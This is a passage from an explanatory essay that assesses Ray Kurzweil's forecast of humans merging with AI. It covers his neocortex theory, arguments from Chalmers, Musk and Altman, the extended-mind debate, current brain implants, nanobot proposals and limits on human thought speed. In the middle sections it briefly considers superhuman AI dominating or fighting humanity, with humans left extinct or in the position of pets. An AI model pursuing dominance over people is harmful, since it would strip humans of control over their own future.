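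That is still well short of the "many millions-fold" extension by 2045 that The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* quotes from his latest book. A millionfold increase takes twenty doublings, so a person who began with equal parts in 2032 would not reach it until 2052. To reach it by 2045, people would have to connect to more than a hundred brains' worth of computing at the start. This is possible in principle, because anyone who can connect to the cloud can rent more computing, but the increase would then depend on their budget as well as on the technology.

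Kurzweil told Science Friday that merging with machines will "feel the same", except that thoughts will appear in our heads without our having to type anything. He compares it to how we already use our phones, which he finds "a little slow". According to Mediafax, he also expects nanotechnology to rebuild our bodies in the 2040s and 2050s, making them stronger and more resistant than natural ones.

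Kurzweil's dates for the connection are not entirely consistent. A passage from his 2024 book in Publishers Weekly places it around 2045 and says that people will engineer the interfaces "aided by superhuman AI". On this account, machines would surpass humans first and then help them catch up. For some years, humans would depend on the willingness of more intelligent systems to help them, and merging could not yet protect anyone.

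### Why more neocortex should mean more intelligence

Kurzweil wants to give people more neocortex, the part of the brain he thinks made humans intelligent. The neocortex appeared in early mammals about 200 million years ago as a sheet the size of a postage stamp. In his 2014 TED talk, *Ray Kurzweil on Get Ready for Hybrid Thinking*, Kurzweil says it let a mouse whose escape route was blocked invent a new one, whereas animals without one had fixed behaviours that could change only over many generations. The human neocortex is the size of a table napkin, folded to fit into the skull, and makes up about 80 per cent of the brain.

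Kurzweil thinks the whole neocortex runs a single algorithm. In his 2013 interview with Fortune, he describes the neocortex as about 300 million copies of one module, each containing roughly 100 neurons. Each module learns to recognise one pattern. The modules form a hierarchy in which each level's output is the next level's input, and the levels become more abstract towards the top.

Reading the word "apple" shows how this is supposed to work. Some modules respond only to the crossbar of a capital A. When one of them detects a crossbar, it sends a signal to a module for the whole letter, which sends a signal to a module for the word. Signals also travel downwards. Once the word module has received A, P, P and L, it lowers the threshold of the modules that recognise an E, so that even a badly written E counts.

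Five levels further up, a module might combine a certain fabric, voice and perfume and recognise that Kurzweil's wife has entered the room. Modules for "ironic", "funny" and "pretty" are ten levels above that. Kurzweil says these modules are no more complicated than the crossbar module, and that their patterns are sophisticated because of the number of levels beneath them.

If he is right, people could become more intelligent simply by adding more modules of the same kind and stacking further levels on top of the existing ones. They would then be able to think thoughts more abstract than any human has had. Kurzweil believes this happened once before, about two million years ago, when our ancestors acquired larger foreheads with room for more neocortex. He credits that expansion with making language, music, art and science possible. The next one would take place in the cloud, where, he says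 in an MIT Sloan article, the neocortex "won't be limited by an enclosure".

The theory also supports premise 4. The whispering assistant thinks with her own mind and gives her employer only the conclusions. An artificial module, by contrast, would exchange signals with the person's own neurons and take part in recognising a face or finishing a sentence, as a biological module does. If the person's thinking already consists of millions of such modules working together, there is no obvious reason to count only those inside the skull as part of it.

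However, there are several reasons to doubt the theory. Kurzweil himself says that it conflicts with the approach of much neuroscience, which looks for different algorithms in different regions of the brain. If the regions do work differently, one standard module would not be enough, and engineers would have to know which kind of tissue to add.

More brain tissue does not by itself produce more intelligence. Kurzweil notes that the cerebellum contains more than half of the brain's neurons, yet he doesn't credit it with our capacity for abstract thought. Some whales have a larger neocortex than humans but have not developed science. The growth of the human neocortex may have been necessary for language and art but not sufficient. If so, a second expansion might bring much less than the first.

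Kurzweil's account of learning creates a further difficulty. He says that we build the hierarchy with our own thoughts, so the extra levels would contain nothing useful when someone first connected to them. A newborn baby also has a neocortex, but takes years to learn to read. Kurzweil would presumably reply that machines can copy what other machines have learned. But the upper levels have to work with the lower ones, which each person has built from different experiences. A ready-made level that fits one person's modules for faces, voices and words might not be able to process the signals from another's. The artificial levels would then need training on each user's brain, at least where they connect to it, and the user might need a long time to learn to use them.

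Artificial neural networks became more capable when engineers added layers, which makes it plausible that a deeper hierarchy can be more intelligent. But engineers normally train all the layers of such a network together and can adjust any connection. They cannot do this with a living brain, so the success of deep learning does not show that a person could gain a deeper hierarchy by attaching new layers to an adult brain.

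### What would be wrong with being left behind?

Kurzweil makes life without merging sound quite pleasant. Around 2001 he predicted that people who chose to remain biological would hardly notice the singularity. Machines would seem to them like "transcendent servants", friendly and able to meet all their material and emotional needs. Looking after humans would take only a tiny part of the machines' mental effort. This makes premise 6 harder to defend, because Kurzweil has to explain why anyone should give up such a life.

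Kurzweil wants people to merge with machines because he believes humans are by nature a species that extends itself. In the same essay, he calls the wish to leave people as they are "a misplaced fond remembrance of what human beings used to be". In his latest book, as quoted by The New Republic, he calls merging "a means to a higher end". He argues that once people have backed up their brains on a better material, their behaviour can match their values, and they will no longer die because their bodies fail. He also expects the extended neocortex to make them better at art, love and humour.

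He repeated this view in autumn 2026, when he became an adviser to Subsense, a company that hopes to reach the brain with nanoparticles inhaled through the nose. In September he said that "the whole point of humans is to go to greater frontiers" (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). In November he went further, saying in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), "We expand how we think. That's the definition of humans."

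Even if this describes humans well, it does not follow that they should keep expanding by every available means. A person can also value growth without wanting to match the machines. Someone who becomes ten times more intelligent has grown enormously, even if AI has grown a thousandfold. In the November interview, Kurzweil also counts AI itself as part of our expansion. We put language and purpose into a machine, he says, and "that's a way of us expanding who we are". If building AI already expands us, his ideal gives people less reason to connect AI to their brains.

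Other advocates put more weight on the dangers of not merging. Chalmers, in the 2010 paper that analyses the intelligence explosion, considers where humans would fit into a world that contains machines of greater than human intelligence. He finds four options:

- *extinction*;
- *isolation*, in which humans and machines have little or no contact, perhaps because one group lives in a virtual world;
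- *inferiority*, in which they share a world but humans have the lower place;
- *integration*, in which humans become superintelligent themselves.

Chalmers arrives at integration mostly by ruling out the alternatives. Extinction is obviously bad for humans. He compares isolation to a country cutting itself off from progress elsewhere. Inferiority may be unworkable, because the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster than we do, and it might greatly diminish the significance of our lives. He concedes that inferiority would be more attractive if the machines valued our happiness above everything else, which is roughly the life Kurzweil imagines for people who stay biological, but Chalmers would much rather be the machines' peer.

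The list applies only once people have built such machines, so it gives no reason to build them. It also leads to a more drastic merger than an implant. Chalmers thinks that to match machines' speed and capacity in the long run, we will probably have to give up our biological core entirely. People might do this gradually, with tiny devices that each learn to imitate one neuron and then replace it.

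Elon Musk founded the brain-interface company Neuralink in 2016. The following year he warned that humans who are not connected to AI risk being "like a pet". This is Chalmers's third option, and it differs from Kurzweil's comfortable alternative mainly in tone, since humans in the position of pets might still regard the machines as transcendent servants. The stronger part of Musk's point is that a pet's comfort depends on its owner's goodwill. Musk has also called humanity the "bootloader" of digital superintelligence. As Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* explains, a bootloader is a small program that prepares a computer for its main program and then has nothing left to do.

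Sam Altman used the same comparison in *The Merge* (2017), predicting that humans will either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or find out what a successful merger looks like. He expects superhuman AI to arrive unless we destroy ourselves first. His main argument is that two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He therefore calls a merger "probably our best-case scenario" and wants everyone to be on one team.

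But conflict comes from incompatible aims, and humans fight each other despite belonging to one species. An AI that did not want to dominate anyone would not threaten unmerged humans, while merged humans with very unequal power might well threaten one another and people who had declined to merge. Altman's argument works only if merging also brings people's aims into agreement, and he gives no reason to think that implanting an electrode would do this.

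The software engineer Alex Hudson (2017) points out in *We're not in the merge* that Altman assumes the machines will want to take us with them. Kurzweil makes the same assumption when he expects superhuman AI to help build the interfaces. Chalmers makes it explicit when he suggests that people might design AI to value human enhancement. But if they succeeded, the AI would be on our side before anyone merged with it, and Altman would have much less reason to worry about conflict.

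Altman has recently described his aims in milder terms, writing on 1 May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, contrasts this with Altman's earlier statements, including his 2016 remark to *The New Yorker* that he would love to have his brain uploaded to the cloud. A brain interface can be a tool that augments its user, so the two positions are not strictly contradictory. But a tool leaves its user human, whereas in 2017 Altman expected us to design our own descendants. The name of his company Merge Labs, which The Debrief expects to compete with Neuralink, suggests that he has not given up the idea of merging.

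These advocates have different goals for merging, which affect how much merging they need. Kurzweil could be satisfied with any large increase in human ability. Chalmers wants humans to be the machines' equals, which may require leaving biology behind. Musk and Altman want humans to be safe, so for them a merger that made people cleverer but left AI far more powerful would be a failure. The newsletter Hyperdimensional gives a similar reason, that it is hard to see how humans could keep their collective grasp on the world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine".

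### Is using a phone already a merger?

Altman wrote in 2017 that the merger had started a few years before. His evidence was that phones direct what we do and when, social media feeds determine how we feel, and search engines determine what we think. He admitted he had become addicted to the internet. Hudson, however, was fairly sure that no merger had begun.

Altman describes influence, which is different from merging. A casino also affects what its customers think and feel without becoming part of their minds. He adds that the algorithms optimize for their creators' goals. A feed that keeps a man awake until two in the morning to earn advertising revenue works against his interests, so it is odd to consider it part of his mind.

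*The Extended Mind* (1998), by Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark, offers a better argument that people have already merged with their devices. It compares two people who want to visit a museum. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, so they argue that we should say the same about Otto, even though his belief was partly in the notebook.

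Clark and Chalmers argue that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would call it thinking were it to happen inside the head. They do not apply this to everything a person uses. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds there without checking. He also wrote down the entries because he had already accepted them, though they were less sure that this is necessary.

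By these standards, a phone's contact list is a good candidate, because its owner carries it everywhere, entered the numbers and never questions them. Web search results do worse, because the user has not accepted them before and often has good reason to doubt them. The same is true of a chatbot's answers, unless the user has stopped checking them, which would meet the condition of trust but is worrying.

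The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reject the argument. They accept that Otto's brain and notebook affect each other, but say that being connected to a thinking system does not make something part of it. A pencil, for example, helps a mathematician calculate but does not think. They add that the marks in a notebook, unlike thoughts, have meaning only because people have agreed on what they mean. Another critic, Robert Rupert, points out that human memory has peculiarities a notebook lacks, such as the way old associations can interfere with learning new ones. He thinks it simpler to say that Otto has a poor memory and makes good use of a notebook.

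Clark and Chalmers can reply that these differences matter to a psychologist who studies memory but not to whether Otto has the belief. The dispute is partly about how broadly to use the word "mind", but it matters to Kurzweil because premise 4 makes a similar claim about computers in the cloud. If Clark and Chalmers are right, he can defend that premise by arguing that the location of a process makes no difference in principle to whether it is part of a mind. But then billions of people would already have merged with their phones to some extent, and they are still no match for the best AI systems. Information still has to pass between brain and phone through their eyes and thumbs, which is slow.

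If the critics are right, putting the device inside the skull does not solve the problem. A nanobot would still be merely connected to the neurons around it, unless the artificial process were of the same kind as the brain's own. Kurzweil's artificial neocortex is supposed to run that kind of process, so it could satisfy even Adams and Aizawa if his theory of the neocortex is correct. A faster link from the brain to an ordinary chatbot would not satisfy them.

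Kurzweil seems to regard the phone as an early and inadequate stage of the merger. In September 2026 he described external devices as a barrier that slows our access to AI, and said, "Ultimately we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain". Removing that barrier would save the time people now spend typing and reading. To make people more intelligent as well, the connected computers would have to do some of the thinking that the neocortex now does.

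## How close are brain interfaces to what the merger requires?

For a computer to do part of the neocortex's thinking, it would have to receive signals from neurons all over the neocortex and send useful signals back. On Kurzweil's account, the interface would need to do four things:

- read the activity of a large share of the neocortex;
- write signals to those neurons selectively enough to contribute to a thought;
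- handle the codes in which the brain represents ideas as well as those for movement;
- work for decades in healthy people without injuring them.

Current implants are good at reading a small patch of brain tissue that controls movement. They fall short of the merger's other requirements, some by much more than others.

### How an implant reads the brain

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which a nearby electrode can detect. Neuralink's N1 implant sits in the skull above the motor cortex, the region that controls voluntary movement. *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain* (Forlini, 2026) describes it as a device the size of a US quarter with 64 wires, each thinner than a human hair. According to Neuralink, the wires carry 1,024 electrodes, and the implant sends its data wirelessly to an app that translates the data into commands.

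The app has to learn this translation from each user. A paralysed man watches a cursor and tries to move his hand along with it, while the software notes how often the neurons near each electrode fire. In its simplest form, the decoder is then

v = W·r,

where r is the list of firing rates, v is the cursor's velocity (one number for left and right, another for up and down) and W is a table of weights. If the neurons near one electrode fire faster whenever he tries to move right, that electrode gets a positive weight for rightward motion. Nobody has to know why those neurons fire. After some minutes, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, users stop thinking about their hand and the cursor simply goes where they want.

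Synchron, Neuralink's closest competitor, implants its device without opening the skull. Surgeons push the Stentrode, a mesh tube like the stents that hold arteries open, through a vein until it lies next to the motor cortex. *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface* describes sixteen platinum electrodes on the mesh and a lead that runs to a unit below the collarbone. An infrared link carries the data through the skin.

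The easier operation yields a much coarser signal, because the electrodes stay inside the vein and pick up the combined activity of many neurons. In Synchron's first human study, which *Endovascular approaches to neural interfacing* summarises, researchers could distinguish five to seven attempted movements in each of four patients. A choice among seven movements conveys at most 2.8 bits. The patients sent emails and managed their finances by combining the implant with an eye tracker.

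### Speed and coverage

Researchers usually measure cursor control in bits per second, using a grid of targets. If the grid has N squares and the user makes C correct and E wrong selections in t seconds, the rate is

log2(N − 1) × (C − E)/t.

On a grid of 1,025 squares, each correct selection adds ten bits and each wrong one subtracts ten. A user who hits nine correct squares and one wrong one in ten seconds therefore scores 8 bits per second.

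Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive an N1, scored 4.6 bits per second in his first session and reached 8.0 within months of his operation in January 2024, according to Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024). Three people in a 2017 Stanford study achieved between 1.4 and 3.7, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that another N1 user passed 10 bits per second in his first week.

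Typing has improved too. In Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026), participants attempted finger movements that stood for letters, and a language model corrected the result. They could calibrate the system with as few as 30 sentences.

| System | Task | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2017 | Cursor | 1.4 to 3.7 bits per second |
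| Neuralink N1, first user | Cursor | 8.0 bits per second |
| Neuralink N1, fastest named user | Cursor | Over 10 bits per second |
| Ordinary mouse, able-bodied user | Cursor | 8 to 10 bits per second |
| BrainGate, the system Brown University describes | Typing | 22 words per minute, 1.6% of words wrong |
| Neuralink N1 | Typing | Up to 40 words per minute |

The N1 figures come from the company and describe its best users. Even so, the implants now work roughly as well as a mouse. That is remarkable for someone who cannot move their hands, but an able-bodied person would gain almost nothing from an implant.

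These rates are also a poor guide to how much of the brain a device can reach. In the weeks after Arbaugh's operation, many of the threads slipped out of his brain. Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient* reports him saying that only about 15 per cent remained in place, which would leave about 150 working electrodes. His score fell to around 2 bits per second. Neuralink's engineers then rewrote the software that interprets the signals, and his score returned to about 8 without another operation.

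He could do this because steering a cursor takes only two numbers and a click, and a small sample of neurons provides enough information for that. An interface that worked with the whole neocortex would need far more electrodes. Giving each of Kurzweil's 300 million modules a single electrode would take as many electrodes as there are on about 293,000 N1 implants.

The number of electrodes on a device has grown slowly. *Brain-computer interface*, a clinical review, dates the first human implant of the 96-electrode BrainGate array to 2004. Between that implant and the N1 in 2024, the number doubled about every six years. At that pace, a device with 300 million electrodes would arrive around 2130. To have one by the end of the 2030s, engineers would have to double the number every ten months.

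Neuralink plans to go from about 1,000 electrodes to 3,000, but *An Integrated Brain-Machine Interface Platform With Thousands of Channels* (Musk, 2019) already described arrays with up to 3,072 electrodes on 96 threads. Building such an array evidently took much less time than making one that surgeons could put into patients. Kurzweil can answer that his forecast never depended on wires, since he expects nanobots to make the connections. In that case, the slow growth of electrode counts is weak evidence about his date, but he also can't cite the progress of today's implants to support it.

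### Writing signals into the brain

The N1 only records. The merger would also require the artificial part of the mind to send its results back into the brain, and there is much less evidence that interfaces can do this.

Doctors have stimulated nervous tissue for decades. NDTV's *Why Brain Implants Are More Than A Sci-Fi Fantasy* explains that cochlear implants have fed sound to the auditory nerve since the 1960s, and that pulses deep in the brain reduce the tremors of Parkinson's disease. Both treatments are useful but crude. A deep-brain stimulator, for example, changes the activity of a whole region without conveying any message to it.

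Neuralink is attempting something more precise with Blindsight, an implant for blind people. A camera in a pair of glasses films the surroundings, and the implant converts the images into patterns of electrical stimulation in the visual cortex. Infobae's *Elon Musk confirma que “pronto” llegará el chip cerebral de Neuralink* (2026) reports that stimulation made monkeys move their eyes as if they had seen something. By November 2026 the company had not reported implanting the device in a person. Musk expects early users to see something like Atari graphics and later users to see better than people with natural sight, including in infrared.

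In 2021 Eduardo Fernández and colleagues reported that a blind woman with 96 electrodes in her visual cortex could recognise some letters. This worked because the visual cortex is laid out like a map of the visual field. Stimulating one point produces a spot of light in one place, so an engineer who knows the layout can draw a letter with several spots.

Nobody has a comparable map for ideas. Even if Kurzweil is right that the neocortex has modules for "ironic" and "funny", a device would have to find them in a particular person and stimulate them without activating neighbouring modules. An electrical pulse spreads to many neurons around the tip of the electrode, so writing to the brain is less selective than reading from it with the same hardware.

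### From movement to thought

Implants that restore speech seem to come closest to reading thoughts. Sean Metzger and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, reported in 2023 that a woman who had lost her speech after a stroke could communicate at 78 words per minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong. Neuralink has begun its own speech trial and aims for 140 words per minute, a normal conversational speed.

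However, the San Francisco system decodes *attempted* speech. Its electrodes pick up the commands that would move the lips, tongue and jaw. In 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford decoded sentences that people only imagined saying, with an accuracy of up to 74 per cent. They too recorded from the motor cortex, where imagined speech produces a weaker version of the pattern for attempted speech. The decoder can therefore pick up a thought only after the person has put it into words.

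Matt Angle, who heads the implant company Paradromics, expects to move "cognitively upstream from language". He told Forlini that an implant could identify what a hungry person wants to eat and perhaps order it. Decoding that desire might be simpler than it sounds if the device only has to choose among a few dishes. But Kurzweil's extra neocortex would have to take part in thoughts that nobody has had before, so there would be no list to choose from.

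Machine learning can find patterns nobody understands, which is the best reason for optimism about decoding neural codes. Neuralink said in October 2026 that it had trained its decoders on 50,000 hours of brain data before fitting them to individual users. If people's brains are similar enough, this should cut the time each user spends on calibration. But the training works because the engineers know what the user was trying to do, such as moving the cursor to a target on the left. With an abstract thought, they have no independent record of what the user was thinking, and the user's description may be vague or mistaken.

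A module in the cloud would also have to keep up with the neurons it connects to. Paradromics has measured a delay as low as 6 milliseconds for its implant while decoding over 100 bits per second. *Clinical Study* states that this benchmark doesn't carry over directly to other uses, but the hardware seems fast enough. The delay caused by distance is harder to reduce. A signal in optical fibre takes about 10 milliseconds to travel to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away and back, while a spike passes from one neuron to the next in about one millisecond. Slow, deliberate reasoning could probably work with this delay, but rapid exchanges such as those Kurzweil describes between letter and word modules would need computers close to the body.

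### Safety, wear and replacement

The N1 and the Stentrode are used only in trials, and no such implant is on sale in the United States. Forlini counts about 26 people with an N1 and 15 with a Stentrode in November 2026. A few days after her article appeared, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Neuralink to start a *pivotal* trial, a late-stage trial that a company uses to support its application for approval. It is open to people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, quotes the company as saying it had worked with more than 30 participants by then. She also stresses that the FDA has allowed the trial but has not approved the implant, and that a successful trial would not automatically lead to approval.

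Fewer than 200 people worldwide have received a brain-computer interface, according to a Financial Times article summarised in Reporter.gr's *Οι επενδυτές στρέφονται μαζικά στα εγκεφαλικά εμφυτεύματα που διαβάζουν τη σκέψη*. Some had it for only a few days, including a man who tried one during treatment for brain cancer. In July 2024, Musk forecast that Neuralink would have a thousand patients by 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*.

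The early safety record is good. The four patients in Synchron's first study had no serious adverse events or blood clots in the year after the operation, and Neuralink says it has seen no serious adverse events caused by its device. Neuralink also appears to have reduced thread retraction. For its second participant, it reduced brain movement during surgery and the gap between the implant and the brain's surface, and it observed no retraction afterwards. Yet only 39 per cent of his electrodes worked, so retraction was not the only problem.

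A few dozen people are too few to rule out a rare complication. If an implant caused a fatal infection in one user in 200, there would be an 86 per cent chance of seeing no case among the first 30. A paralysed person may reasonably accept such a risk to be able to write to friends and work again. The risk would be much harder to justify for a healthy person who wants to think faster, and Kurzweil's proposal needs millions of healthy people to take it.

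Implants also become outdated. In January 2026 Musk announced that an implant with three times the capability would arrive later in the year. Someone who already has an N1 would need another brain operation to benefit from it. The faster the technology improves, as Kurzweil's law predicts, the sooner an implant becomes obsolete and the more often its owner has to choose between surgery and falling behind. Keeping most of the computing in the cloud, as Kurzweil proposes, would let engineers upgrade it without surgery, but the contacts in the brain would still limit what passes through.

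### Interfaces without surgery

The obvious way to bring brain interfaces to healthy people is to avoid opening the skull. Caps with electrodes on the scalp already exist, but the skull weakens the brain's signals, and the caps cannot yet reliably turn thoughts into commands. Damien Coyle, who directs a research institute for human augmentation at the University of Bath, thinks non-invasive methods could improve a lot, though he agrees that they locate signals less precisely than invasive ones.

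Altman's Merge Labs launched in January 2026 with $250 million and a research programme, but no working interface. It wants to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes and to send information in and out with ultrasound. Ultrasound travels well through soft tissue, and researchers can already use it to watch changes in the brain's blood flow. But blood flow lags neural activity by a second or more, so the molecules would have to make the activity itself detectable with ultrasound. They would also have to get into the right cells without harming them.

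Subsense, the company Kurzweil advises, would control its inhaled nanoparticles with a cap containing magnetic coils, which would make the particles stimulate neurons or transmit data on neural activity. Oreskovic saw a non-working mock-up of the cap in September 2026. The company had raised $27 million and was testing parts of the technology, some of them on mice. Subsense (2026) describes its work as preclinical, and it wants to offer medical uses before any consumer product.

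Subsense presents its work as a descendant of Kurzweil's ideas and quotes his 2003 description of nanobots as a significant improvement over surgical implants. But its nanoparticles are specks of material that respond to an external magnetic field. They cannot steer themselves to a chosen neuron or process information there. If Subsense succeeds, it will have built a less invasive and perhaps very valuable interface, but not the nanobots Kurzweil described.

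### What nanobots would have to do

*Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, a 2019 paper by Nuno Martins and colleagues, gives the most detailed design for brain nanorobots. It proposes three kinds, which would travel through the bloodstream, cross into the brain and settle beside or inside its cells. One kind would sit where a neuron's spikes begin, another at the connections between neurons, and a third in the glial cells that support them. Together they would monitor about 86 billion neurons and 200 trillion connections and transmit up to 6 × 10^16 bits per second to a supercomputer.

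Power is one obstacle. A very efficient link between two computer chips uses about one picojoule (10^−12 joules) per bit. At that rate, sending 6 × 10^16 bits per second would take 60,000 watts. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and nearly all of the extra energy would turn into heat inside the head.

A more modest design, with one robot for each of Kurzweil's 300 million modules, would need only 0.3 watts for its links if each robot sent 1,000 bits per second. So energy doesn't rule out the kind of merger he describes if a summary of each module's activity is enough. The robots would still need a power source, perhaps sugar in the blood, but no one has built a robot of that size that runs on it.

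Size is the next problem. The brain's capillaries are only about 7 micrometres wide, and red blood cells have to squeeze through them. A rigid robot that got stuck would block the vessel and starve the tissue beyond it, causing a tiny stroke. In December 2025 engineers at the Universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan presented what they called the smallest fully programmable autonomous robots. These can swim, sense temperature and change course, but they measure about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres and are powered by light. To work inside a capillary, they would have to be at least thirty times narrower and use another source of power, because it is dark there.

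Robots that fit would then reach the blood-brain barrier, a layer of tightly joined cells that keeps most foreign material out of the brain. They could stay inside the vessels, as the Stentrode does, but they would pick up a weaker signal there. If they crossed, the brain's immune cells would probably attack them, as they attack electrodes, which often become surrounded by scar tissue. Each robot would also need to get into position against the flow of blood and signal to the computer which neurons it had reached. Doctors would want a way to remove the ones that failed.

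None of these obstacles proves that nanobots are impossible. Immune cells already cross from the blood into tissue, follow chemical signals and run on sugar. But white blood cells evolved over a very long time, and engineers don't know how to design anything similar that contains a radio. Martins and colleagues offer an engineering proposal but no prototype that could be tested on an animal.

### Brain maps and emulation

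A detailed map of the brain might help researchers decipher the neural codes by showing how the neurons that respond to different things connect to one another. Uploading would require even more, because a computer would have to reproduce everything in the brain that matters to the mind.

Brain mapping has advanced quickly. In 1986, biologists published the first complete wiring diagram of an animal's nervous system, that of a worm with 302 neurons. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. In April 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing around 200,000 cells and 523 million connections.

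Researchers first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the mouse while it watched videos. They then cut the tissue into more than 25,000 slices, photographed each one with electron microscopes and used machine learning to trace the cells from slice to slice. This let them compare neurons' responses with their connections, and they found that neurons with similar responses tend to connect. An engineer would need this kind of information to attach an artificial module to the right place.

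A human brain is about 1.2 million times the size of that cubic millimetre, so mapping all of it would take a little over twenty doublings. If brain databases double every year, as Kurzweil claims, a complete human map would be ready around 2045, fifteen years later than he predicted in 2001. The images of the mouse tissue take up about 1.6 petabytes, so those of a human brain would take up roughly two million petabytes.

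Even a complete wiring diagram may not be enough to simulate a brain. Scientists have had the worm's for forty years and still can't reproduce all of its behaviour in a simulation, because the diagram doesn't give the strength of each connection or the effects of chemicals that act across the whole nervous system. Results from the fly are somewhat encouraging. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) used the FlyWire map to build a simple computer model in which every neuron follows the same basic rule, and it correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. But predicting which cells take part in a reflex falls far short of reproducing everything a fly does, let alone what it has learned.

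All of these maps also required a dead brain, so the method could not give a living person a larger neocortex. At best, it could produce a copy of the person whose brain was mapped, and whether that copy would be the same person is a philosophical question.

### Kurzweil's interface dates

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 high-bandwidth connections to the brain would be perfected and implants to improve memory and reasoning would be coming into use. With three years to go, implants are in trials for people who cannot move or speak, and none of the devices described here improves a healthy person's reasoning. Chad Bouton, who heads Neuvotion, told Forlini that the FDA might clear a brain-computer interface within three or four years. If he is right, a medical device that replaces a computer mouse will become available at about the time Kurzweil expected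 implants that improve memory and reasoning.

Kurzweil's date of 2030 for nanobots in the brain already looks unachievable. A treatment normally goes through years of animal studies before the first human trial, and there is no nanobot to begin them with. A connection between the neocortex and the cloud is also very unlikely at any point in the 2030s. The first BrainGate patient received an electrode array in 2004, and its successors are still experimental 22 years later. If someone put a working nanobot into a patient tomorrow and progress took equally long, the technology would still be in trials in 2048.

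That comparison may be too pessimistic. Neuralink went from its first patient to a pivotal trial in less than three years, and investors put more than $1 billion into brain-interface companies in 2026, compared with $1.56 billion over the previous four years combined. Kurzweil also expects superhuman AI to do much of the engineering, which could make both past schedules irrelevant. It might design a better electrode in an afternoon, or a nanobot that no human would have thought of. But doctors would still need a ten-year trial to learn whether the device was safe in someone's brain for that long, unless AI could predict the effects so well that regulators no longer required the trial.

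## Would merging let humans keep pace with AI?

Even if engineers overcome these obstacles and healthy people can safely connect their neocortex to computers in the cloud, whether they can keep up with AI depends partly on how fast their own brains can think. Musk has assumed that people think much faster than they can type or speak. In 2018 he said that Neuralink's long-term purpose was a high-bandwidth interface that would let people be "symbiotic with AI", because communicating through one's fingers is "just too slow". Two biologists at the California Institute of Technology disagree that typing and speaking are what slow people down.

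### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that people perceive, decide and act at about 10 bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They calculate the rate for a task from the number of different things a person could have done in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task.

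For a fast typist who copies 120 English words a minute, the calculation is

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

A keystroke on a 32-key keyboard can carry up to five bits, since 2^5 = 32. But English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit to what a reader could already guess. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when they have to type random letters.

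The typist's fingers might still be the bottleneck, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks in which people take in information first and act on it later. The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'* recounts how an American teenager, Tommy Cherry, solved a Rubik's Cube blindfolded in 12.78 seconds in January 2023. He studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds and turned it for the rest. Specifying one of the cube's possible arrangements takes about 65 bits, so he took in nearly 12 bits per second. If his hands had been the main bottleneck, he would have needed far less time for looking than for turning. A memory champion studied a shuffled pack of cards for 12.74 seconds, taking in 18 bits per second, and began recalling the order only five minutes after first seeing it.

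Other activities range from about 5 bits per second for reacting to one of several signals to 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Machines can already work much faster. Measured the same way as a typist, a program writing 100 words a second would produce 500 bits per second, and its owner could run many copies at once. People pursue one train of thought at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that almost nothing is known about why humans can't have a thousand thoughts in parallel.

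Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would exchange about 10 bits per second with a computer through any interface, so a telephone would be fast enough. The fastest N1 user scored just over 10 bits per second at cursor control, which is consistent with their prediction, though the limits of today's implants could also explain the score.

### What the estimate leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objects that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He told *The New York Times* (2024) that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He and J. Andrew Pruszynski later published a reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, in *Nature Neuroscience* (2025). However, Sauerbrei found the original argument convincing for conscious tasks.

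The implant maker Paradromics, which has a commercial interest in high data rates, offers a figure for movement. In Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential*, the company counts 14 major groups of joints, gives each one ten possible positions and samples them ten times a second:

14 × log2(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second.

The figure of 465 is an upper limit for this set of joints and positions, because the calculation assumes that each joint could be in any of its ten positions a tenth of a second later, whatever the other joints are doing. In reality, hips and knees move together when someone walks, and an arm cannot jump from one position to another.

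Paradromics is more persuasive about what patients want. A paralysed man could play a basketball game by telling a robotic arm which hoop to aim at, but he would miss most of the fun of playing. This is a good reason to build fast implants for people who cannot move or see. Such implants don't help a healthy person keep up with AI, because progress in science, business or politics depends mostly on how fast people can think deliberately.

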